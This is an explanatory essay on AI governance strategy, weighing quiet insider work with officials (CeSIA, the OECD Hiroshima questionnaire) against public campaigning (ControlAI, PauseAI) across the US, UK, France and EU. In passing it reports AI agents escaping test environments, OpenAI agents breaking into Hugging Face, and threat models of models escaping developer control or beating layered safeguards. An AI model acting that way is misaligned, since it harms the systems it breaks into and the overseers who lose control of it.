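# Can AI policy be changed without broad public attention?

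## What is being asked, and who makes AI policy

AI policy is the mix of laws, regulations, export controls, spending and official promises through which governments try to steer artificial intelligence. Much of the recent argument is about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time, which come from a few companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. People who want governments to do more about the dangers of these models have long disagreed about how to persuade them. Some write private memos for the few officials who decide. Others give interviews, collect signatures and organise voters, because they expect officials to side with a rich industry unless the public pushes back. If those who write private memos can get what they want on their own, AI policy can change without broad public attention.

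The answer matters most to people who lack the time or money to do everything. A group of ten that spends a year briefing a ministry can't also spend it recruiting volunteers, and a funder faces the same choice with money. Time is also short, because a public campaign may take years to build and a sympathetic minister may be gone in months. If policy can be changed without broad public attention, mass campaigning is a waste, and it may do harm if it makes AI a partisan issue. Otherwise, people who work quietly with officials may be improving the wording of documents that nobody will enforce.

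### Four kinds of attention

"Public attention" covers at least four things that a quiet strategy might do without: news coverage, public debate outside the field, activism (organised pressure such as protests and petitions) and elections. A policy can avoid one of these and still depend heavily on another.

In early November 2026 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the EU's AI Act, sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about AI agents that had escaped their test environments. The Act already requires companies to report such incidents, so the office could ask without a public campaign or a vote, but it still relied partly on reporters. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

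Elections are even harder to avoid. In *The invisible side of AI governance*, Charbel-Raphael (2026) defends private work with officials but concedes that access to them "most likely evaporates on election day". The author, whose surname is Segerie, co-founded CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, and spends much of his time working with European officials. Advisers who never discuss AI with voters may still lose their access when voters remove a government over an unrelated issue, such as food prices.

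### Salience, insiders, outsiders and mandates

*Salience* is how much the public notices an issue and weighs it when voting. A policy can be unpopular with nearly everyone and still have low salience if nobody changes their vote over it. Political scientists use *quiet politics* to mean policymaking on low-salience issues, which officials, experts and organised interests settle among themselves.

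*Insider work* means influencing policy through direct, mostly private contact with officials, or by taking a job in government. Companies do this too. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, lobbied for months before the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). *Outsider work* means influencing policy through the press, public statements, protest, elections, or letters and calls to politicians from their constituents.

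A *public mandate* is visible public support for a policy that officials can cite and expect to answer for at elections. Outsider work often seeks a mandate but fails to get one. For example, a protest by two hundred people outside a company's headquarters is outsider work, but no minister can cite it as evidence of what the country wants.

Charbel-Raphael warns that insider/outsider, invisible/visible and executive/legislative are different distinctions, though they tend to cluster in practice. His example is ControlAI, a campaign group that briefs British members of Parliament. If it met privately with a backbencher, an MP with no government post, the direct contact would count as insider work, but it would be aimed at the legislature, and the campaign around the meeting is fairly visible. Insider work at the AI Office is also partly visible, since its staff work inside an institution but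 publish some of what they do. A constituent's letter to an MP is private but still counts as outsider work.

When somebody claims that insider work succeeded, the cause might have been the privacy of the conversation or the office held by the person listening. The next campaigner would draw a different lesson from each explanation.

### Five stages of policy change

"Success" also needs a careful definition, because a policy passes through roughly five stages and a strategy that works well at one can be useless at the next.

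1. **Reaching the agenda.** Somebody with the power to act accepts that there is something to decide. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, showed that AI had got this far on 30 November 2026, when he announced a cabinet committee on AI with himself in the chair, according to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*.
2. **Writing the text.** Often a few people do this, and a few words can reverse the effect. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would bar states from placing certain new duties on AI developers. One of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it so that stricter state laws would stand.
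3. **Adoption.** A legislature votes, an executive signs, or an agency issues a final rule. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 after a technology trade group had asked him to veto it.
4. **Enforcement.** Somebody checks, and penalises those who break the rule. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported. The evaluation unit had 36 staff when those powers arrived, by the count in Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.
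5. **Survival under a later government.** New officeholders inherit the policy and keep it, or don't. Some laws fall sooner: Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act in May 2026, under the same governor who had signed the original.

The stages don't always happen in this order, and some policies skip stages. CeSIA seems to have had a modest win at the second stage. A working group at UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, was drafting a report on "red lines" for AI. The draft covered prohibited uses of AI but not prohibited behaviours by AI systems. Charbel-Raphael says that CeSIA wrote the missing section and that it was included in the report. If he is right, CeSIA influenced the report, though governments don't have to follow it.

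### Who decides in the United States

Authority over AI in the United States is spread across different institutions, and a campaigner must persuade anywhere from one person to several hundred, depending on the policy instrument.

The president can make a good deal of AI policy alone. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task* (2026) describes three steps Donald Trump took that year. In June he ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release. On 29 September he signed a one-page accord on self-policing with six technology companies, and on 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force, which has 120 days to send the president its recommendations, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar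 Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Anyone who wants to influence such decisions has to persuade only the president or the people he listens to, but a successor, also acting alone, can undo most of them.

Agencies work under powers that Congress has already given them. The Commerce Department decides which advanced chips may go abroad. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, voted two to nothing in July to seek comment on a statement that some state AI laws conflict with federal rules.

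Many people must agree before Congress can pass an AI law. A statute needs a majority of the 435 House members, in most cases sixty of the 100 senators to end debate, and then either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. After the November 2026 elections, Democrats hold at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. That is less than two-thirds of either chamber, so from January an AI law will need either Trump's consent or a large number of Republican votes. A smaller group can stop a bill before it gets a vote, because committees control what reaches the floor. To protect their jurisdictions, some incoming committee leaders were already lobbying in November against a special House panel on AI.

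The fifty states also legislate on AI. According to an industry count in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), states introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, told a panel in December 2026 that states had stepped in because Congress had not acted. Campaigners and companies that fail to change policy at the federal level can therefore try state legislatures such as California's or New York's.

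Whether those state laws will stand is in dispute. *Preemption* means a federal rule that overrides or bars state laws on the same subject. Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, but the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither a president nor an agency can override a state law without Congress. The main federal attempts at preemption over the following year came through an order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement. As Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out, none of them was a statute.

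### Britain, France and the European Union

In Britain, the executive is drawn from the legislature. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, is also the MP for Vale of Glamorgan, and he reported to the House of Commons on the summer's AI incidents (Narayan 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). Burnham had to return to Parliament through a by-election before he could stand for the Labour leadership. He became prime minister in July 2026 without a general election, because Labour already held a large majority.

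Backbenchers therefore have more influence than their formal powers suggest. Labour's rules let one-fifth of its MPs trigger a leadership contest, and in 2026 that meant 81 MPs, according to Gulf News' *Burnham's comeback could trigger Labour leadership battle and reshape politics*. A backbencher who has been briefed can press a minister and may later become one. Charbel-Raphael sees roughly this model behind ControlAI's campaign and thinks it makes sense in Westminster systems.

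Expert bodies and committees advise on AI policy but do not decide it. The AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, relies on companies' voluntary cooperation because there is no statute on frontier AI. A Commons committee has asked for such a law and for a separate regulator. According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the committee also insisted that ministers, who answer to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept.

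Parliament has a much smaller role in France. According to Charbel-Raphael, the president's office sets the long-term direction, while the prime minister's office and a few ministries decide what the French AI safety institute does and what position France takes on changes to EU law. He would rather talk to the "2-3 people in the executive branch who matter" than try to persuade a whole parliament, though he says that with three times the staff, he would assign a third of them to work with parliamentarians. His estimate draws on experience, but his organisation is built around access to such officials, so the estimate is better evidence of how a practitioner spends his time than of how many people matter.

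French legislators matter less partly because the main law, the AI Act, was made at EU level. The hundreds of elected members of the European Parliament and the 27 national governments had to agree on it. Despite his preference for executives, Charbel-Raphael calls the Parliament decisive in getting rules for general-purpose models into the Act. Once the law was in force, the group of decision-makers shrank. For those models, it now consists mainly of the AI Office, the Commission department above it and the commissioner who must be willing to fine an American company. National authorities share the work on other parts of the Act, including the ban on AI "nudification" apps that began to apply on 2 December 2026, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) explains.

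### International forums

Governments send delegations to the UN Security Council, the G7 and G20 groups of large economies, and the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. Nearly all the delegates come from the executive branch, and there is no world parliament to lobby instead. Only a few of them need to be persuaded on any one text, but a single powerful government can make an agreement worthless by refusing it. Charbel-Raphael calls the United States' position the ultimate bottleneck in several forums over the eighteen months to July 2026.

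Britain's Burnham wants the G20 to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI at a summit in November 2027, while Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

### Public attention from 2022 to 2026

Before late 2022, AI policy was mostly a matter for specialists. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and that November Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park.

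On 1 July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and further incidents became public over the summer. Trump and the six companies signed their accord in September.

In the US elections on 3 November 2026, voters passed more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. In one exit poll, 56% of respondents called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* cites an October poll in which fewer than 1% named AI and data centres as the most important issue.

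## The case for working quietly with officials

Charbel-Raphael estimates that about 70% of CeSIA's work is invisible to outsiders. That part consists of private memos and letters, each for a single policymaker. He thinks people who worry about AI underrate such work because they never see it. He lists decisions that he believes somebody brought about in private, such as the European Commission's choice to let civil society, and not just companies, help draft its code of practice for general-purpose models. He says CeSIA wasn't involved in most of these decisions, and in many cases he doesn't know who was responsible.

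He makes a practical case that private work gets results campaigners overlook, and he wants both private work and public campaigning to continue. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, goes further in *Seductive Salience* (2026), arguing that public attention often makes AI policy worse. The two claims are independent, since public attention could do harm whether or not private briefings work.

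### From the bazooka to the trusted adviser

Charbel-Raphael describes three ways to behave in a meeting with an official. He started with the one he calls the bazooka, as newcomers with technical training often do. They arrive with a prepared briefing, deliver an urgent message and pay little attention to what the official needs. This makes some sense if they don't expect to get another meeting.

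The "useful assistant" listens first. She finds out what the official is working on that month and helps with it, even if it has little to do with her own concern. She might send a short note on a question that puzzles him, or introduce him to somebody he should know. Often she uses the note to show him that he can back a measure without political risk, because another official document already uses the same framing. Weeks or months later, he calls her with a question closer to what she cares about. By then he trusts her advice, and she can tell him what worries her.

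A bad meeting does more harm when the audience is small. The House of Commons has 650 members, so a campaigner who annoys a third of them still has more than 400 left to try. If only three or four people in a government handle AI and they all know each other, the first one she annoys may warn the rest. Charbel-Raphael therefore accepts the bazooka approach for parliaments but advises against it in ministries.

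He also doubts that public posts reach these officials. CeSIA studied its own LinkedIn page and found that most likes came from people already in the AI safety community. Only direct messages had reached policymakers.

An adviser who works quietly with officials may never get round to warning them about the risks of AI. Charbel-Raphael concedes that an adviser who keeps postponing the warning becomes a sycophant, and his later post, *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), describes cases where organisations left the risks out. CeSIA removed the page about AI risks from its website to look more institutional, which he now calls an error. Around ten civil society organisations wrote a joint submission to an international consultation without naming a single specific risk, because they feared that a sceptical official would stop reading. CeSIA hesitated for two weeks,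 then declined to sign and sent its own version, which named the risks. He considers the others' choice defensible. But if every organisation does the same, officials will meet many worried people without learning which risks worry them.

Private work also gets little correction. When a think tank publishes a weak report, its rivals can attack it and its funders can read the attacks, but few people outside a ministry see a weak memo. The official who receives it may just stop replying, perhaps to other AI safety groups too, and none of them will know why. Building trust slowly is good advice for a competent adviser, but outsiders can't easily tell which advisers are competent.

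### A few officials or a whole parliament

Charbel-Raphael prefers ministries to parliament in France because he thinks a well-briefed cabinet adviser is worth far more than a well-briefed MP chosen at random. He adds that existing law doesn't cover many questions. On his reading, the EU's AI Act doesn't apply to military uses or to models that a company runs only internally. His example is Mythos, an Anthropic model that is alarmingly good at finding security flaws in software and that the company had not released on the EU market. A parliament could widen the law, but for now only the executive could respond.

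His one American example is Scott Wiener, the state senator behind California's frontier AI law SB 53. He says he has no experience in the United States, but he thinks reaching Wiener was particularly effective. This suggests that campaigners should find whoever controls the text rather than always prefer the executive. In France, the person who controls the text usually works for a minister.

Insiders can lose their access at an election, as Charbel-Raphael concedes, but ministers' priorities can also change quickly without one. AI safety specialists went to the Paris summit in February 2025 expecting that governments would still respect the process begun at Bletchley. Britain, the United States and several other countries from that process refused to sign the summit's statement, according to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI.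 Its author admits underestimating how fast political priorities were shifting.

Companies also want to see the same few officials. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* reports that Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying, counted 97 meetings on AI between senior Commission officials and outsiders in 2023. Industry had 84 of them, including ten for Google alone, and civil society had 12. Charbel-Raphael takes these figures as a reason for his side to ask for more meetings. They could equally be a reason to look for other ways to influence policy, where Google has less of an advantage.

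### A worked example: the Hiroshima questions

In 2023 the G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The G7 later asked the OECD to find a way to monitor who follows the code. The OECD used a questionnaire, which 25 organisations completed in the first round, according to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

CeSIA worked on the questions and, according to Charbel-Raphael, made sure they covered whistleblower protection. It also pressed for a question about thresholds, meaning the point at which a severe risk from a model becomes unreasonable unless the developer addresses it. Neither question is in the original 2025 text, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*. The closest item there is a request to explain how the organisation defines and classifies risks,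 "such as unreasonable risks". Both questions were therefore presumably added in version 2.0, which the OECD (2026) launched in Paris on 28 May.

Officials already had to revise a questionnaire, and CeSIA could help by offering them wording without voters needing to hear about it. The wording was also safe, since companies had accepted a very similar passage on thresholds in the commitments they signed at the Seoul AI summit in 2024.

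The change could matter because participants have to answer every question and the OECD publishes the answers in full. A company with no protection for whistleblowers must admit it, dodge the question in public or stay out of the scheme. More than 50 organisations, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and a preparatory school, had pledged to report under the new version by the end of May.

Organisations can easily stay out, however, because the scheme is voluntary. The OECD's staff check that a participant is based in an eligible country, has answered all the questions and has provided working links, but they do not check whether the answers are true, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. Being on the published list is not a certification. The OECD may remove an organisation that gave inaccurate information, but somebody else would probably have to discover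 the inaccuracy. CeSIA could get the questions in without public attention, but a journalist, researcher or customer will have to read the answers for them to change how a company behaves.

Charbel-Raphael judges CeSIA's work partly by how often official documents cite its recommendations. Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI objects that officials cite language they already find acceptable, so a high count may show that officials have shaped CeSIA rather than the reverse. An insider can get the best available result within the *Overton window*, the range of proposals that officials can support without seeming extreme, but has trouble widening it. Charbel-Raphael takes this criticism seriously. The Hiroshima example supports both men, because CeSIA seems to have added something that was missing, but in wording that companies had already accepted.

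The value of such additions depends partly on whether safety measures fail independently. Insiders tend to think of safety as a stack of imperfect layers, such as testing, reporting, audits and liability. If three layers each fail one time in ten, and their failures are independent, all three fail together only once in a thousand times. But if a capable AI system can beat all three with the same trick, they fail together one time in ten, and the second and third layers add nothing. Charbel-Raphael accepts that the argument for layers doesn't hold in that case. He still thinks another rule is worth adding, because he expects rules to fail for more varied reasons than technical safeguards do. Many outsiders expect the layers to fail together, so they see little point in refining details such as the wording of a questionnaire.

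### Leicht on what attention does to policy

Leicht first argues that the effects of AI are hard to see. Its benefits, such as faster growth, reach people indirectly, and few will credit them to AI. Layoffs in one town are much easier to notice. The public may get no clear warning of the dangers that concern him most, such as the misuse of AI in biology, before something terrible happens. He therefore expects most voters to learn that AI is important without learning why.

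People will then fill the gap with what already troubles them. If they worry about work, they will blame AI for unemployment whatever its cause. Politicians have the same incentive, because a new issue helps them most when it supports what they already say. Leicht's examples are Senator Bernie Sanders, a longtime critic of corporations who now calls for a pause in AI, and Senator Josh Hawley, an opponent of big technology companies who has turned against AI developers.

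Support for AI policy will then rise and fall with those older grievances. It will depend on how voters feel about the economy and what else is in the news, neither of which people working on AI policy can control. The resulting laws will target those grievances and may do little about the danger.

For some problems this hardly matters, since a roughly correct law is good enough. Leicht puts redistribution in this group. If AI destroys many jobs, governments will move large sums to the people who lost them only if the public strongly demands it. Public attention also helps to block a proposal, because coalition members need only agree on what they dislike. He thinks this is how very different groups defeated the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025.

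Leicht puts frontier safety and international treaties in the opposite group, where a policy that is nearly right can be worse than none. Heavy restrictions on public model releases, for example, might lead companies to keep their best models for internal use. In an interview, ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis* (2026), he says that most of the frightening scenarios involve such internal models being stolen or escaping their developer's control. A law that voters regard as tough could then increase the danger.

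| | Needs attention | Needs precision |
|---|---|---|
| Leicht's examples | Redistribution after job losses; blocking a bill | Frontier safety rules; treaties |
| Why | Too large or too contested to pass quietly | A slightly wrong version may do harm |
| His advice | Prepare good proposals before the anger arrives | Settle the matter early, among experts and officials |

The advice in the middle column is also a form of quiet work. Leicht expects politicians to demand special taxes on the use of AI, which he thinks would be bad policy. He wants experts to explain to those politicians beforehand why a higher corporate income tax would be just as popular and do less damage.

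Officials can also be imprecise when few people are watching, which weakens his argument. In the same interview, Leicht says that the American arrangements of 2026 are far too closely tailored to cyberattacks. Mythos frightened banks, which contacted the Treasury, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent became heavily involved. The government then built its approach around early access to new models, so that defenders could repair their software before attackers got the same tools. That approach makes sense for software but little sense for a model that can design pathogens, because nobody can produce and stockpile vaccines against thousands of possible diseases in advance. The banks' worry shaped this policy much as Leicht fears voters' worries will shape others. Keeping the public out reduces the number of grievances, but it doesn't ensure that the people still involved understand the problem.

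Supporters of regulation have another reply, which Leicht calls rational. If companies won't accept any rules and will spend heavily to prevent them, talking to them privately is pointless and only public anger will move them. Leicht answers that companies should compromise now, because angry voters will eventually impose something much worse. He may well be right, but then companies would be compromising out of fear, and they would have little reason to do so if they expected the public to stay indifferent. Leicht's argument therefore supports making a deal shortly before the public starts paying attention, but it doesn't show that policy can change without the prospect of that attention.

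He also says he loses sleep over what this approach means for democracy. But he argues that voters elect representatives to work out solutions and can judge the results afterwards. He would give American officials until at least the next presidential election. This is less reassuring because he also suggests that both sides should use their political money to discourage candidates from raising certain AI issues, which would make it harder for voters to judge what officials had done.

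### His case against building a movement

Seven months earlier, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), Leicht had applied similar reasoning to the groups trying to organise ordinary people around AI risk. He gave four reasons for thinking they would probably do more harm than good.

One reason to work quietly with officials is that *the requests must keep changing*. A movement needs a simple demand that its members can remember, as the campaign to take Britain out of the European Union had. In AI, the right demand depends on technical facts that change. Leicht argues that if activists had organised around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or around a limit of 10^25 computing operations for training a model, their demand would have been unworkable by 2025. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could see whether fewer people were dying. No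 comparable figure exists for the risk of an AI catastrophe, so a change of demand looks like a betrayal.

The Brexit example is weaker than it seems. Leicht points out that UKIP, the party that had campaigned to leave, did poorly in the years after the referendum. But its former leader, Nigel Farage, has since drawn many of the same voters to another party, which campaigns mainly on immigration and complains that elites thwarted Brexit. Movements can evidently change their demands, but it's less clear that they can change them in the direction a technical expert would recommend, which is what Leicht needs from them.

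He also expects more popular causes to take over the movement. Complicated arguments about losing control of AI won't attract many people, so organisers will recruit people worried about jobs, the environment or the power of technology companies. Those members will outnumber the founders and change the agenda. Politicians can then satisfy a general wish for regulation with a law that does nothing for safety. The local votes of November 2026 fit his prediction fairly well, since they restricted data centres but not AI models. However, an organiser could reply that these voters were angry anyway, and that a movement that avoids them can't influence what they ask for.

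Leicht's third worry is *astroturfing*, which means presenting an organised and funded campaign as spontaneous public feeling. When 5,000 people contact a legislator, he argues, she treats the calls as a sign of what many others think and cares little about the 5,000 votes themselves. If she learns that a foundation paid to organise the callers, she can no longer rely on the calls to judge wider opinion, and she may start to discount genuine calls too. Leicht reports that senior officials in the Trump administration were already tracing the funding of AI safety groups and dismissing advice that they could link to the major funders.

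But he gives no case in which such a discovery made AI regulation lose public support. His main example is hypothetical: supporters of the 2025 moratorium could have dismissed the opposition if safety groups had spent the previous months organising it. Legislators can also learn something about public opinion from polls and election results, whoever paid the organisers. And by his own account, officials dismiss funded experts as well as funded crowds, so working quietly doesn't protect safety groups from being dismissed.

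Finally, Leicht fears *harm to the experts' credibility*. Few people know the field well enough to distinguish a careful researcher from a protester who shares some of her views. He recalls how the downfall of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur, damaged AI safety. Leicht takes research on the *radical flank effect*, the help or harm that a movement's radicals do to its moderates, to suggest that radicals can help if people see them as clearly separate. He doubts that people would see them that way in this case, because the same funders may pay for both. Funders could reduce that problem by supporting only one of the two, though some other group would then have to pay for the protests.

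Leicht still wants the public to be heard, through narrow organisations that can honestly speak for a particular group, such as artists or workers. He points to Encode as a model, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material. Such groups give politicians a reason to act without tying every expert to one movement.

### The argument from speed

Time may be the best reason for working quietly. Leicht says in the ChinaTalk interview that most of the loss-of-control events that would move the public to act would themselves be catastrophic, so governments need to act before they happen. Public movements grow fastest after a visible disaster, but officials can act on a memo about one that hasn't happened yet. Leicht thinks that useful safety measures are already available and need only policymakers' attention.

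The executive can also move quickly when it wants to. The Trump administration had promised to leave AI alone, yet after Mythos it issued the June order on examining new models. Such moments are *policy windows*, short periods when a problem, a ready proposal and political willingness coincide. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* describes another, which followed the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Someone who already has an official's trust and a drafted proposal can use a window that would close before a new campaign could get started.

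But it takes time to earn that trust. Charbel-Raphael himself thinks that a single half-hour meeting with a minister's chief of staff changes almost nothing, and that officials need to hear the same message repeatedly from independent people. An adviser who starts after the window opens is probably too late. Legislators are also noticing AI faster than the argument suggests. By his count, 40 members of the US Congress had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control by July 2026, and the number had been doubling about every five and a half months. He considers only about three of them champions who push for safety even when it does them some harm.

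Insiders also get results much faster from an executive than from a legislature. In late 2025, Leicht urged safety advocates and their opponents in the technology world, in *A Coalition For The Future*, to agree on a "grand bargain" before AI politics became uglier. Advocates would get federal safety rules for frontier models, and their opponents would get preemption of state AI laws. He wrote that few of the people he spoke to at a conference in Berkeley would have refused the deal if it had been up to them, but the two camps distrusted each other. A year later, Congress had still not passed it. Getting experts to agree was probably easier than getting hundreds of legislators to vote for the result.

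Charbel-Raphael admits to a similar problem abroad. If the United States refuses to cooperate until 2029, he says, much of CeSIA's strategy will have to wait until conditions change. He mainly responds that anyone with access to the White House should use it now.

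## The case for winning a public mandate

An adviser who gets into the White House may still find that nobody there wants to fight the AI companies. A strict rule on frontier models would cost those companies a great deal, and the official who imposed it would probably get little credit. People who want a public mandate think voters have to give officials a reason to act, and they offer several independent arguments for this.

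### Telling people before persuading them

Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's campaign among British politicians, set out the simplest argument in February 2026. Most of the lawmakers he meets have never heard of superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly everything, or of the worry that it could kill everyone. He divides political work into four steps: getting a lawmaker's attention, informing her, persuading her, and finding something for her to do. Alfour finds persuasion the easiest step, because lawmakers already want to stay alive, but policy organisations tend to treat it as the difficult one and so worry about looking respectable. He most often shows lawmakers a 2023 statement in which company heads and leading academics warned of extinction from AI. He has more trouble getting the meeting, and then thinking of something useful that a single backbencher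 can do.

Experts had warned Alfour that politicians wouldn't listen to talk of extinction or binding rules. After little more than a year of briefings, 112 British lawmakers had backed a statement about both. Alfour blames the bad advice on what he calls the Spectre, the AI safety community's habit of always finding a cleverer project to pursue instead of telling the public and politicians what it is afraid of. Each project is defensible, but it also spares people an awkward conversation with friends at AI companies. As a result, he says, the public heard about the danger ten years late. He also thinks that people who work in AI policy because they fear extinction have a duty to say so, regardless of what staying silent might achieve.

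Several readers replied that signatures and briefings aren't policy. One counted only 35 members of the House of Commons among the 112, with the rest in the House of Lords or the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish assemblies. Of five signatories this reader looked up, one had spoken about superintelligence, while the others had said nothing about AI or had talked about deepfakes, sexualised images and data centres. That month, 33 MPs had backed a Commons motion asking for limits on chatbots, so a few dozen signatures may reflect a general dislike of AI. Alfour pointed to two Lords debates in January, on extinction risk and on a possible moratorium on superintelligence. The reader had forgotten them but wasn't much impressed, since the Lords have little power and debate several subjects every working day.

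Another reader made the more damaging objection that a lawmaker can sign a general statement after one briefing because she risks nothing by doing so, but won't vote to stop companies from making large sums unless she accepts the reasoning behind the law. Alfour answered that he is trying to build a series of public acts, each harder and more important than the one before. His campaign did show that some experts had misjudged what politicians would listen to, but it hadn't yet shown that any of those politicians would oppose a minister or a large employer over AI.

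### Plain speech and private praise

Alfour's complaint that insiders count citations of language officials already liked points to a practical problem. An adviser who raises only safe subjects can't discover that an official is ready to discuss an alarming one. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group that warns about superintelligence, gives an example in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). At a dinner with an elected official, he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, and the boldest remark anyone made was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence wiping out humanity was a much bigger worry, and that it could start within three years.

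Soares wants people to name the problem they believe in, without embarrassment. He says they can do this politely and can tell a senator that she needn't agree. He objects to advisers who fear superintelligence but mention only terrorists with bioweapons, because listeners can often tell when someone is holding back.

Soares reads the defeat of SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, the same way. A friend who helped draft the bill concluded that it was slightly too controversial. But Soares thought that annual reports made no sense as a response to extinction, so politicians suspected *regulatory capture*, the steering of rules toward the regulated industry's interests and away from the public's. He concedes that the veto fits both readings.

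His better evidence is the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They asked about seven national security professionals for an endorsement. Five praised it strongly and a sixth gave a qualified statement. The sample is tiny, and most of the famous people they emailed without an introduction never answered. Some members of Congress praised the book privately, but none would yet do so in public.

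Soares takes their reluctance as a sign that work remains. Their reluctance may also be the best evidence he offers for a public mandate. These members needed a political reason to state their views publicly. They already agreed, or said they did, so another private conversation would probably have changed little.

Some of Soares's readers liked his advice but disliked the tone it might encourage. One warned that if a speaker treats a claim as obvious when the listener doesn't find it obvious, she will feel unable to ask why. Soares answered that people shouldn't pretend to be more certain than they are.

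### What officials expect at the next election

Leicht opposes mass campaigning, but he too assumes that elections change votes in Congress. He writes in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* that nobody wants to enter an election year with a recorded vote against child safety and a political group ready to exploit it. Politicians who can't tell what voters will reward prefer to say nothing. In his ChinaTalk interview, Leicht described many policymakers in both parties as "still hiding" on AI because they didn't know which way opinion was moving.

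In February 2026, Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that a growing number of Democrats had made AI regulation central to their campaigns. They had some reason to, since only 26% of American voters felt positive about AI and 46% felt negative, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash*. But hardly anyone in the Cato Institute's October poll named AI as their top issue, and politicians have little to fear from voters who dislike AI but vote on prices. Campaigners already have public opinion on their side, but they need people to care more about the issue.

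Holly Elmore, executive director of PauseAI US, which is part of an international campaign to halt frontier AI development, made the case for winning a public mandate in 2023. She proposes that the public supply the spirit of a law, meaning what it should achieve, and that experts write the letter. The experts would then bargain from a stronger position, because politicians who refused them would lose votes. Outside testers who rely on a company's goodwill also have to worry about losing access to its models, but a company that faces a suspicious public may beg them to come in. Elmore denies that campaigning takes staff away from research, since it draws on people with different skills.

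*Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* (Green-Lowe, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by looking at incentives. Jason Green-Lowe led the Center for AI Policy, a group that lobbied Congress and has since closed. He estimates that American AI governance has three researchers for every advocate and thinks the ratio should be reversed. Research helps when nobody understands a problem, but he considers this one well understood: executives collect much of the profit from releasing a model early and bear little of the harm if it goes wrong. Changing that takes political effort. He makes the modest request that developers be required to get a second opinion, for example from an auditor, an insurer or a regulator, before releasing a billion-dollar model.

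He estimates that a strict system would cost the industry about $1 billion a year and the government $60 million. He values a life at $1 million, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing a billion deaths is worth $1 trillion. That benefit would exceed the costs even if his cost estimates were far too low. But the comparison depends on his assumption that the law would reduce the risk by about that much.

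Green-Lowe also answers Leicht's worry that a clumsy campaign will harden the opposition, and argues that waiting is risky too. If safety groups talked about catastrophe for years and never proposed a bill, people would doubt their sincerity. If the groups kept quiet, people would later ask what they had been hiding. A campaign can also fail through bad luck, even when its supporters make no mistakes. In the summer of 2001 Congress was seriously considering a Patients' Bill of Rights, but it dropped the subject after the attacks of 11 September.

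But much of what he calls advocacy is talking to congressional staff and keeping a bill ready for a crisis. Charbel-Raphael recommends something very similar for ministries. Hiring more people to do this might be wise, but it wouldn't produce a public mandate.

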